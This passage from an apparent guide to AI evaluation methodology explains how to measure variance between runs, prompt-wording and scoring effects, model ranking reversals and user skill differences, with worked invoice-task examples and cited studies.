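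Setting the temperature to 0 removes the variance between runs but can add to the variance between questions. *GYROval* cites a true-or-false example by Evan Miller in which the model's chance of a right answer at temperature 1 ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of those chances is 1/12 and the average variance between runs of the same question is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time. The variance between runs falls to 0, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total for a single run is unchanged. More runs could have averaged out the 1/6 between runs at temperature 1, but only more questions can reduce the effect of the 1/4 between questions at temperature 0.

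Wang found the same trade-off in real data from CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. In comparisons between models, randomness between runs caused more error than the choice of questions at temperature 0.8, but less at 0.2. The total error was about the same at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. A model with a 68% chance of the right answer on every true-or-false question scores about 68% at temperature 1 and 100% at temperature 0.

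Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured a run variance of exactly zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all ten of their survey questions. They queried the model at deterministic settings and describe the zero as a lower bound. To learn how much a product's results vary, a team should test it at the settings customers will use.

### Repeating each cell

A cell is one combination of task, wording and, where people take part, user. The 20 folders and six templates in Part A make 120 cells. To estimate the run variance:

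1. Send each cell's prompt to the model several times as separate calls, without a fixed seed and without a cache, which would return a stored response instead of a new one.
2. Mix the order of the calls, so that the runs of one cell don't all happen in the same minute.
3. For each cell, add up the squared distances of the scores from the cell's mean, and divide by the number of runs minus one. Dividing by the number of runs would give too low a figure, because the mean comes from the same few scores.
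4. Average these variances over all the cells.

Here is the calculation for four folders with one template, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Folder | Right answers in 5 runs | Cell mean | Variance within the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The average variance is 0.125. On a test of 50 folders with the same average variance, the overall score would have a standard deviation of √(0.125 / 50) = 0.05 between runs, or 5 percentage points.

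The separate variances are worth keeping because all of the randomness here comes from two folders. The team can measure how much of the variance comes from the scorer by having it grade the same saved outputs again.

### Why a few overall scores are not enough

Many evaluators instead run the whole test a few times and take the standard deviation of the overall percentages. Wang simulated this with 100 tasks, five runs and a 50% chance of success on each attempt. This shortcut estimates the same quantity as the cell method, but its estimates had about 500 times the variance.

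In that example, the overall score has a true standard deviation of 5 points between runs. In 95% of studies, the shortcut would estimate it at between 1.7 and 8.3 points, and the cell method at between 4.8 and 5.2. The cell method is more precise because it compares five numbers for each of 100 tasks, while the shortcut compares only five numbers in total. The cell method's advantage is somewhat larger here because the scores are coin flips. For scores that follow a bell curve, the ratio would be about 100 instead of 500.

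The cell method assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on another. A broken search tool would lower the scores on many tasks in the same run, so the overall scores would vary more than the cell method predicts. It therefore makes sense to calculate both figures, since a much larger figure from the shortcut suggests that something affected whole runs.

### Comparing two models

Wang calls the variation between runs prediction noise and the variation due to the choice of questions data noise. Their relative sizes change when two models are compared. In what Wang calls a paired comparison, both models answer the same questions, and much of the data noise cancels because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. Prediction noise doesn't cancel because it is independent for each model, so the two models' prediction-noise variances add up.

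Wang shows how much this matters on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The last column is the difference needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
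| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

Averaging several answers per problem can help more when comparing two versions of one model. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same saved model, scoring them throughout on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the standard error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the standard error from randomness in the answers. Averaging 36 answers per problem would make the two equal and allow Wang to detect differences about a quarter as large. Wang averaged over only five successive versions from each run, which turned a borderline difference (1.7 standard errors) into a clear one (3.5).

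Nearly all the problems that are hard for one version of a model are also hard for another version, so comparisons between unrelated models will usually have more data noise. Wang still found more prediction noise than data noise in most comparisons at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, but tested only benchmarks with right or wrong answers. The result also doesn't apply to the accuracy of a single model, because differences in difficulty between problems don't cancel out without a second model's score to subtract.

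### Where ReasonBENCH puts the randomness

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *ReasonBENCH*. They tested 12 models with a plain prompt, and one small model with ten reasoning strategies, such as sampling several solutions and taking a vote. They ran each combination on six benchmarks, with 30 runs as the standard. Repeats explained only 1.2% of the variance in the strategy data and 0.6% in the model data, while 24.8% and 26.7%, respectively, remained unexplained.

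Potatmitis and colleagues fit the repeat term within each combination of system and benchmark, so it captures only changes in a system's overall score on a benchmark from run to run. Suppose a model solves puzzle 12 and fails puzzle 30 on one run, then does the reverse on the next. Its overall score stays the same, and the repeat term is zero. The analysis has already accounted for each system's average performance on each puzzle, so the change ends up in the unexplained remainder. By the definition used here, most of that unexplained quarter is run-to-run randomness, so the study supports Wang's view that there is a lot of it.

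Chance probably accounts for part of the repeat term too. The benchmarks average about 85 items each, so even if chance affected each item independently, overall scores would differ slightly between runs and the repeat term would be about 0.3%. Shifts affecting a whole run therefore seem to have been small, especially in the model data.

Randomness on single items was still enough to change rankings. On one benchmark, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs. In tests of three strategies, scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. That differs from Wang's result on CRUXEval, perhaps because the strategies call the model many times and build on its answers, so small differences grow.

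### Intraclass correlation for agents

Mustahsan and colleagues propose summarizing an agent's consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs)

A value near 1 means the scores differ mainly because some tasks are harder than others, and a value near 0 means the differences are mainly luck.

In the four-folder example, the cell means have a variance of 0.197. Each folder has five runs, so the analyst subtracts a fifth of the run variance (0.125) to remove the part due to luck, which leaves 0.197 − 0.125 / 5 = 0.172. The ICC is then 0.172 / (0.172 + 0.125) = 0.58. Without the subtraction, it would be 0.61.

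Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the ICC without subtracting run-to-run noise from the variance between questions' average scores. They ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on the easiest questions in GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and the ICC fell from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with all 64. The missing correction explains nearly all of the fall, since their own variances predict an uncorrected ICC of 0.64 for two runs. They attribute it instead to better estimates of how hard the questions are. They recommend 8 to 16 runs for simpler tasks and at least 32 for complex ones because the ICC levels off by then, but the corrected ICC wouldn't have this downward trend.

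A higher ICC also doesn't always mean a more consistent agent. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-4o solved 6.6% with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 solved 44.2% with an ICC of 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent, but their figures imply a run variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between runs because it nearly always failed. Its ICC was low because its success rate hardly differed between questions. Reporting the run variance next to the ICC, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, avoids this confusion.

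Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, use the same ratio to ask how well a single run can tell different agent setups apart. Their agents had to find and operate published scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. The setups differed in the instructions, the time limit, the underlying model and two other features, and each ran five times per task. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between setups accounted for 46.1% of the variance in scores, and repeats of the same setup for the other 53.9%. The reliability of an average over k runs is

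k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

which rises from 0.46 for one run to 0.81 for five. Wiedmann and colleagues likewise conclude that comparing setups takes about five runs.

Those percentages leave out unfinished runs. In 42% of the combinations of setup and task, the agent finished on some runs and not on others. Wiedmann and colleagues give unfinished runs no score and report completion separately, while Mustahsan and colleagues count timeouts as wrong answers. How a team scores unfinished runs can change the run variance considerably, so it should choose a method before seeing the results.

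### Changes from one day to the next

A hosted model can change during a study, so the date is a separate source of variation. Researchers can't detect it if they do all their runs in a single afternoon.

Scale AI, a company that builds and evaluates AI agents, reports that the results of identical tests graded by language models changed by up to 10–15% from one day to the next. It suggests that providers keep adjusting their models and that the other requests in a batch can affect how a model processes a question. But it doesn't compare these changes with the variation among runs on the same day, so ordinary randomness might explain much of them. Nguyen and Ahmad compared answers they collected from hosted models in May 2026 with later ones and saw no drift.

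To separate the two, a team can repeat a small part of the study on several dates. Suppose it runs 20 folders five times each, with one template, on each of eight days. With a run variance of 0.125, the average of 100 calls should have a standard deviation of √(0.125 / 100), or about 3.5 points. If the eight daily averages have a standard deviation of 6 points, the variance due to the date is roughly

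6² − 12.5 = 23.5

where 12.5 is the run variance of a daily average in squared points. The standard deviation due to the date is about 4.8 points. Chance alone would produce so large a spread in fewer than one study in a hundred.

The runs should cover weekdays, weekends and different times of day, because server load varies. The team needs to compare each folder with itself across dates, since an update may improve results on some folders and worsen them on others without changing the average. Eight dates are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

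Recorded model identifiers can help explain a sudden jump. In *Specification Before Generation* (2026), for example, a provider replaced its leading model on the day of the test. But an unchanged identifier doesn't prove that nothing changed on the server.

### What more runs cannot show

Rerunning the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty from run-to-run randomness. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which 17 models worked on 89 command-line tasks with six different scaffolds. The leaderboard's published margins of error reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. By those margins, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models differ clearly, but none did when Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold.

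Some models work better with one scaffold than with another, and this interaction alone had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Further runs with the same scaffold would make each model's score more precise for that scaffold, but would not reduce this variation. Messing therefore advises readers to treat margins of error based only on reruns as lower bounds. These margins are still right for the narrower claim that one model does better than another on these 89 tasks with this scaffold.

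## Choosing and testing prompt wordings

Part A of the layout sends every folder to the model through six prompt templates. Differences among the templates' scores measure the effect of wording only if all six make the same request, and a single template that makes a different request can account for most of the differences. Messing encountered this problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. He gave 200 of its questions to three models in four wordings, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the mean score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it stopped partway through. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%.

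One outlier has this much influence because variance uses squared distances from the mean. Suppose the four good wordings scored 83.9%, 84.4%, 84.8% and 85.3%, which gives a variance of about 0.35 squared points. Adding a fifth that scored 60% would raise the variance to about 121, more than 300 times as much. Messing excluded the fifth wording and reported what would have happened if he had kept it.

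### Which wordings count as equivalent

Messing requires all variants to have the same task or grading rubric, the same inserted material, the same answer format, the same level of reasoning and the same method of scoring. Applied to the invoice study, his rules sort some possible templates like this:

| Change to the original template | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the question after the invoices | Keep | Same request, same information |
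| Says "work out the amount owed" instead of "what is the amount owed?" | Keep | Same request, same information |
| Adds "remember to apply any discounts" | Drop | Gives the model a hint |
| Adds "show your calculation step by step" | Drop | Changes the level of reasoning |
| Leaves out "give the total as a number" | Drop | Changes the answer format |
| Asks for the amount overdue | Drop | Different request |

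The hint about discounts may well improve the results. To measure by how much, the team can run every template with and without the hint and treat the hint as a separate fixed factor. Messing recommends doing the same for the choice between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning.

Other researchers use looser definitions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a variant as equivalent if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. This allows additions such as a persona or an emotional phrase. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the label "semantically equivalent" to five rewriting strategies, including one that inserts unrelated background, such as historical trivia, and one that adds hedges such as "roughly". If a prompt asks roughly how much a customer owes, a model that rounds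 the total has followed the instruction, but its answer will be wrong according to the answer key. Variants like these can show how a model handles messy requests, but they should not be used to estimate the wording component.

Replacing words with synonyms can change what a question tests. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words throughout three benchmarks, with instructions to preserve meaning and technical terms. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong answer "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original question tests whether someone knows the name of Maslow's theory, but the new version no longer contains that name. Across 23 models,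 synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, while changes to sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend heavily on particular words. Some of the drop from synonyms probably comes from lost technical terms, which would make many questions harder for people too.

### Writing and checking the variants

The team can prepare its wordings in four steps.

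**1. It helps to write more variants than the study needs.** A study that needs six templates could start with ten or twelve candidates, since some may fail testing. It also helps to list in advance which words must stay and which must not be added. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests the originality of models' ideas for imaginary creatures, used five handwritten paraphrases of its main prompt. The paraphrases varied the verb ("imagine", "picture", "envision") and the noun ("creature", "organism", "living being"). They avoided "extraterrestrial", which would have made the prompt a request for something strange, and "animal", which would have narrowed the choice.

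A language model can also write the candidate wordings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of automated text labeling, instructed a model to preserve the exact task, leave placeholders unchanged and make sure each new prompt still asked for only the permitted labels. The researchers then reviewed the new prompts by hand.

**2. Two people independently compare each variant with the original.** Each answers three questions. Would the same answer be correct for both versions? Does either version contain information or advice that the other lacks? Is the requested answer format the same? The team drops or rewrites any variant that either person rejects.

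A high rate of agreement between reviewers proves little when nearly all the variants are good, because reviewers who approve everything will also agree perfectly. In the study by Romanou and colleagues, three annotators rated paraphrases on a five-point scale and gave about 98% of them a 4 or 5. The researchers therefore mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to check that the annotators used the whole scale. The invoice team could add two templates with a subtle fault, such as asking for the total before tax, and see whether both reviewers catch them.

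**3. Check that the scorer can read the outputs.** Reviewers who read only the prompts can miss a problem like the one with Messing's fifth wording. The team runs each template on perhaps ten folders and counts the responses that break off, contain no total, or give the total in a form the scorer can't match to the answer key. Someone also reads a sample of the responses marked wrong to find any with correct totals.

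**4. Dropping and reporting failed templates.** The report should list every template and give the reason for each rejection. If a template failed only in step 3, the team can also give the result with that template included, as Messing did.

A template that passes both checks belongs in the study even if it scores ten points below the others, because that gap is part of what the study is meant to measure. Dropping it would make the model look less sensitive to wording than it is.

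In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) applied similar filters to a public collection of human-written templates. He removed templates that no longer fitted the current version of a dataset, turned one type of task into another, or were impossible to solve without extra context. One impossible template read "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The expected answer was "other location", a category the prompt never mentioned. Every model fails on such a template, so all models look more sensitive to wording than they are.

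### Where the variants come from

The choice of source determines which population of wordings the results describe.

| Source | What it represents | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by people | Careful prompts by a few writers | Too few, with the writers' shared habits |
| Paraphrases by a model | Fluent, standard phrasing | Too uniform, or changed technical terms |
| Format changes | Different software or templates | May affect the scorer more than the model |
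| Artificial typing errors | Careless typing, at a chosen rate | The rate may be unrealistic |
| Real users' text | The people who wrote it | May also change the request |

Using a model makes it practical to paraphrase thousands of questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased whole benchmarks this way, kept the answer choices in their original order so that only the question changed, and excluded the few cases where the process failed. But Romanou and colleagues point out that a model may replace odd phrasing with standard phrasing that other models handle more easily. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used filtered model-written paraphrases and treats its estimates of instability as lower bounds because real requests vary more.

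The effect of typing errors depends on how many the researchers add. Romanou and colleagues' default setting gives each word a 50% chance of being selected for errors, so about ten words in a 20-word question would contain them. The accuracy of the two models they tested fell fairly steadily as they added more errors. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) instead bases its errors on keyboard layout and the mistakes people ordinarily make when typing. It also covers dictation, where transcription software may rewrite what the user said before the model receives it.

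The opening prompts from Part B are the most realistic source of wordings, but they differ in intent as well as phrasing. One employee may ask for the amount owed and another for a check of the discounts. To isolate phrasing for Part A, the team can collect real prompts, keep those that make the standard request, and turn their phrasing into templates.

A few wordings can't show which features of a prompt matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether six features of grading instructions, including length, sentence structure and choice of verb, predicted how well different models agreed on the grades. None did better than chance. Each appeared to explain 26% to 48% of the variance, but so did random groupings of five paraphrases. If the two shortest of the team's six templates score best, that is very weak evidence that short prompts work better.

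### Brittlebench

Brittlebench measures the effect of many kinds of changes on the same models. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families. Most of their analysis covers six multiple-choice benchmarks. They changed the questions in four ways:

- **Word-level changes:** typing errors, missing short words, and split or merged words.
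- **Padding:** spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.
- **Added text:** personas, emotional phrases or explanations.
- **Paraphrases:** new versions written by GPT-4o.

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original questions to the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
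|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Six open-weight models | 7.1 to 9.4 | 5.4 to 21.6 | 0.8 to 14.8 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Paraphrasing had little effect on any model except GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings. Word-level changes lowered the accuracy of all eight models by at least 6 points. Padding lowered the accuracy of some open-weight models much more than that of the two commercial ones. The paraphrase column is the most relevant for a team that tests a recent commercial model with carefully written templates, and it suggests that the effect of wording on the average score may be small.

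Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance of each model's right and wrong answers into two parts, one reflecting differences in difficulty between questions and the other reflecting changes in the result between versions of the same question. A question adds nothing to the second part if the model gets it right in every version, and adds the most if the model gets it right in half of them. The second part made up about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than 25% for the commercial ones.

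These shares are upper bounds because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so randomness between runs may have caused some of the changes. They assume this randomness is small because they used nearly deterministic settings, including temperature 0 for Claude Opus 4.5. The assumption is weaker for GPT-5, which could not be set to temperature 0 in the tests described earlier.

The figure of half the variance combines the effects of damaged words, padding, added text and paraphrases, along with any randomness between runs. It therefore doesn't mean that careful rewording accounts for half of a model's errors.

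### Rewording and new instructions in creative tasks

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times on each model. Software scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5 and counted the ideas in each response.

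| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 36.4% combines the effect of rewording a request with the effect of making a different one. Only four of the ten prompts were minor variations on the basic request, which changed the phrasing, format or order of information, or added spelling errors. Five others used different strategies, such as giving an example, telling the model to avoid generic ideas or assigning it the persona of a highly creative person. By the rules above, those are different requests, and several of them ask for originality. None of the prompts aimed to change the number of ideas, which may be why the choice of prompt had so little effect on that number. The study also used only one object, so its results don't show whether the best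 prompt for a bottle would also be the best for a brick.

The repeated runs show that a study with single runs can seriously mislead. Leaving out differences between models, the variance in the number of ideas from one model consists of 4.2 parts for the prompt, 10.8 for the model-by-prompt interaction and 33.7 for runs. A researcher who ran each prompt once would attribute all of this variance to the prompts, although 69% of it came from randomness between runs. For originality, that share is 18%.

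### Sensitivity created by the scoring

Early studies reported much larger effects than most of those above. Sclar and colleagues (2024) compared prompts that differed only in formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and the largest gap they found was 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 6.5 million instances, and found that paraphrasing the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Sadrieh cites both studies as evidence that sensitivity to prompts is widespread.

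Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring methods that can miss correct answers. Some methods search the response for a particular string, so they may reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Others compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without using a written response. If a prompt leads the model to begin with "The answer is" instead of a letter, those probabilities may be a poor guide to the answer it would have given.

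Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the results both with rigid methods and with another language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the rigid method compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with such a small standard deviation can't be that far apart; 1.7 points would fit. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates rank the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

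Rules can sometimes replace a model as judge. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used rules that recognize equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The rank correlation was 0.96 with both the rules and the judge. The invoice team can probably use rules too, since a short program can treat "€1,250.00" and "1250" as equal.

Better scoring didn't remove all of the sensitivity to prompt wording. Human annotators graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. At least one template changed the verdict on 27% of the questions overall, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The average scores stayed stable because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

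Vague prompts also cause exaggerated results. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers, on seven datasets. On the multiple-choice datasets, results varied by 20–30% among the minimal prompts but only 2–3% among the detailed ones. The minimal prompts often gave the model so little guidance that it assigned tiny probabilities to all the permitted answers. The scorer then picked the answer with the highest probability, even though these probabilities were nearly meaningless.

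Clear instructions didn't always help. On a set of news articles, the full prompts did worse than the minimal ones for every model, and in several cases their results also varied more. Adding two worked examples for each possible answer gave the most consistent improvement, especially in models trained to follow instructions. The models all had only 3 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the effect may be larger or smaller in bigger models.

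These findings support the rules for choosing wordings. Like Messing's fifth wording, the minimal prompts don't tell the model what form the answer should take. A team that first specifies the answer format and checks the scorer should expect a much smaller wording component than the early studies suggest.

### Why the reported shares differ so much

On MMLU, Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance to wording, while Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of it to changes in the prompt. The figures are compatible because they measure different things.

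An invented example shows how far a share can move without any change in the model. Suppose the invoice model has a 68% chance of success overall, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong score divides as follows:

- tasks, 0.100
- wording, 0.002
- task-by-wording, 0.020
- runs, 0.096

The total is 0.218. An analyst could report any of these shares for wording:

| What the analyst reports | Calculation | Share |
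|---|---|---|
| Wording alone, single answers | 0.002 / 0.218 | 1% |
| Wording and task-by-wording, single answers | 0.022 / 0.218 | 10% |
| The same with one run per cell, so that run variance counts as wording | 0.118 / 0.218 | 54% |
| Wording and task-by-wording, mean of 50 tasks, one wording, one run | 0.0024 / 0.0063 | 38% |
| The same for 50 tasks, six wordings, five runs | 0.00040 / 0.00246 | 16% |
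| The same for 1,000 tasks, one wording, one run | 0.00202 / 0.00222 | 91% |

The last three rows use the variance of the mean score. Averaging over 50 tasks divides the task variance by 50, but it leaves the wording variance unchanged if every task uses the same wording. As tasks are added, the total variance shrinks and wording accounts for a larger share of it. Averaging over six wordings divides the wording variance by six.

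Brittlebench corresponds to the third row, because it uses single answers and one run. Messing's figure is closest to the fifth row, because he averaged over 200 questions, four wordings and eight runs, and also over three models and three temperatures. Haase and colleagues use single responses, but their total includes differences among 12 models, which makes the share for prompts smaller than it would be for one model.

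The variants also differ. Messing's four wordings follow strict rules, while Brittlebench includes misspelled words and quotation marks around the prompt, so Brittlebench would probably report a larger share even with the same denominator.

Teams can avoid this confusion by reporting the components themselves. In the example, the standard deviation among wordings is √0.002, or about 4.5 percentage points, in every row of the table. If the wordings and tasks are similar, a reader can compare that figure with another study's without knowing how many tasks or runs either study used.

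The task-by-wording component needs its own line in the report because average scores hide it. Suppose wording 1 works only on folder A and wording 2 works only on folder B. Both score 50%, so wording seems to make no difference, although it decides the result on every folder. Sadrieh measured this effect on 11 datasets. On average, the gap between the best and worst template was 54% smaller when measured on a whole dataset than when measured on each question and then averaged, so the dataset averages hid more than half of the variation seen on single questions. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and had received further training, and the hidden part was smaller in the larger models.

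A large task-by-wording component matters most to users who depend on single answers. A company that processes thousands of invoices may see the same error rate with either wording, even though the customer with folder A gets a wrong bill with one of them.

### When wording changes the ranking

A model-by-wording interaction, in which a wording helps one model more than another, can reverse a comparison between models. In this invented example, the averages are those of models A and B from the earlier comparison:

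| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 66% | 69% | 69% |
| Model B | 66% | 68% | 61% | 65% |
| Gap | 6 | −2 | 8 | 4 |

A team that used only wording 2 would choose model B. Testing more folders or repeating the runs would make the team more confident in that choice, but would not reduce the effect of having picked wording 2.

If σ²(MW) is the variance of the interaction and both models use the same V wordings, the interaction adds

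2σ²(MW) / V

to the variance of the gap between them. The factor of 2 is there because each of the two models has its own response to each wording. Messing counts scaffolds as prompt variants. If wordings affected models as unevenly as scaffolds did in his Terminal-Bench data (a standard deviation of 3.5 points), the gap between two models would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 3.5²), or about 4.9 points, with one wording and 2.0 points with six. Scaffolds also change the model's tools, so the interaction with wording alone is probably smaller.

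A wording's average effect doesn't show how much the effect differs between models. In Kostić and colleagues' MMLU results, synonyms lowered most models' scores by 7 to 10 points, but the order of the models changed little because the drops were similar. GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-4.1-mini did change places, with GPT-OSS-20b ahead by 0.7 points on the original questions and behind by 0.6 on the reworded ones.

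The opposite happened when Messing varied the instructions for models that judged the safety of other models' responses. Wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean score, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. A study with one judge can't separate these two effects, and reporting only the average effect of wording would make it seem hardly to matter.

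In Brittlebench, a single change to the prompts altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of these reversals may involve models with nearly equal scores, where a few questions can change the order, and some may come from randomness between runs. How much the order changed depended heavily on the type of prompt change. Without worked examples in the prompt, the rank correlation with the original order was between 0.63 and 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or line breaks, but between 0.87 and 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. Splitting words can lower every model's score while leaving the ranking mostly intact.

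The scorer can also produce an interaction between model and prompt wording. Hua and colleagues found that changing the answer options from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of four models on ARC-Challenge. Those models' rankings agreed closely across templates when a judge read the answers, so the reversal probably reflects how the scoring handled each model's answers more than what the models knew.

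A team can look for an interaction by using the two comparisons in *AlienBench*. For each pair of wordings (15 pairs if there are six wordings), the team calculates the rank correlation between the models' scores and the average absolute change in a model's score. A large average change with a high rank correlation suggests that wording affects all the models alike, while a low rank correlation means that the choice of wording can change which model scores highest. With only two models, rank correlation is too crude, and the team should instead list the gap between them for each wording, as in the table above.

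## Measuring differences between users

Part A of the layout involves no people, so it can't show whether a model works better for some users than for others. In Part B, 12 employees each work through the same 20 folders in their own way, and some will get more totals right than others. Some of that difference is luck, and user skill is what would remain with other folders and on another day.

### What counts as skill

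User skill here means a stable difference in outcomes between people who have the same tasks and the same model. An employee who gets about 80% of folders right, week after week, is more skilled in this sense than one who gets about 60%, whatever the reason. The better employee may write clearer requests, catch more wrong totals, know more about discounts or just care more about the result.

A single session can't show that a difference is stable. An employee who slept badly may do poorly on every folder that day, and if the team tests each person only once, it will count this as a lack of skill. If the team retests some employees a week later on new folders, it can check how much of the difference lasts.

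### Why each person needs several tasks

A group average doesn't measure differences in skill. Suppose all folders are equally hard. In one company, every employee has a 68% chance of getting each folder right. In another, half the employees have a 58% chance and the other half have a 78% chance. Both companies average 68%, but the standard deviation between employees is zero in the first and 10 percentage points in the second.

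Giving each employee one folder doesn't help, even if the team keeps the individual results. Each result is a 1 or a 0, and 68% of them are 1s in both companies, so the variance is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218 in both.

The two companies' results begin to differ when each employee has two folders. In the first company, 0.68² = 46.2% of employees get both right. In the second, 47.2% do, the average of 0.58² and 0.78², because an employee who gets one folder right is a little more likely to get the other right. The gap of one percentage point equals the variance between users, 0.10² = 0.01. A gap that small would need nearly 2,000 employees to reach two standard errors.

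Having each person do more folders helps a great deal. Twenty folders contain 190 different pairs, so ten employees who do 20 folders each provide as many pairs as 1,900 employees who do two each. Ten people are still a small sample of a workforce, but the team can distinguish real differences among those ten from luck.

Ranking individuals is harder than measuring how much they differ overall. In the second company, the standard deviation due to luck in an employee's average over three folders is about 26 points, far more than the 10-point spread in real ability. Over 20 folders, it is still about 10 points. A team with 20 folders per person can estimate the user component but shouldn't tell one employee that a colleague is better.

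### Why a session without the model helps

An employee's score with the model depends partly on how well that person reads invoices. To find out how much, the team can have everyone do some folders alone as well. Nobody should see the same folder twice, so the team rotates them, with some employees doing each folder alone and others doing it with the model.

If the employees who do best alone also do best with the model, most of the user component probably reflects knowledge of invoices. If employees rank differently with the model than they do alone, some people get more out of the model than their knowledge would predict.

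### Ability alone and ability with a model

Riedl and Weidmann estimated both abilities for 667 people, using ChatBench data. The 396 multiple-choice questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Some people also gave a provisional answer before they could consult the model, and the full dataset has 11,008 answers. About 20 people answered each question, roughly 5 alone and 15 with a model, so the researchers could distinguish a weak user from one who got hard questions.

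Their statistical model gives each person two abilities and each question two difficulties:

log-odds of a right answer, alone = θᵢ − βⱼ

log-odds of a right answer, with the model = κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ)

Here θᵢ is person i's ability when working alone, and κᵢ is their ability with the model. βⱼ is the difficulty of question j for people working alone, and γⱼ is the change in that difficulty when they have the model. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%.

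Three answers give little information about one person's ability. Taken at face value, a perfect score on three questions would imply unlimited ability. The analysis therefore moves each estimate toward the group average, and moves it further when a person has given fewer answers. Even so, the typical error in the estimate of one person's solo ability (0.91) was larger than the standard deviation between people (0.85). Riedl and Weidmann therefore make claims only about the whole group, not about individuals.

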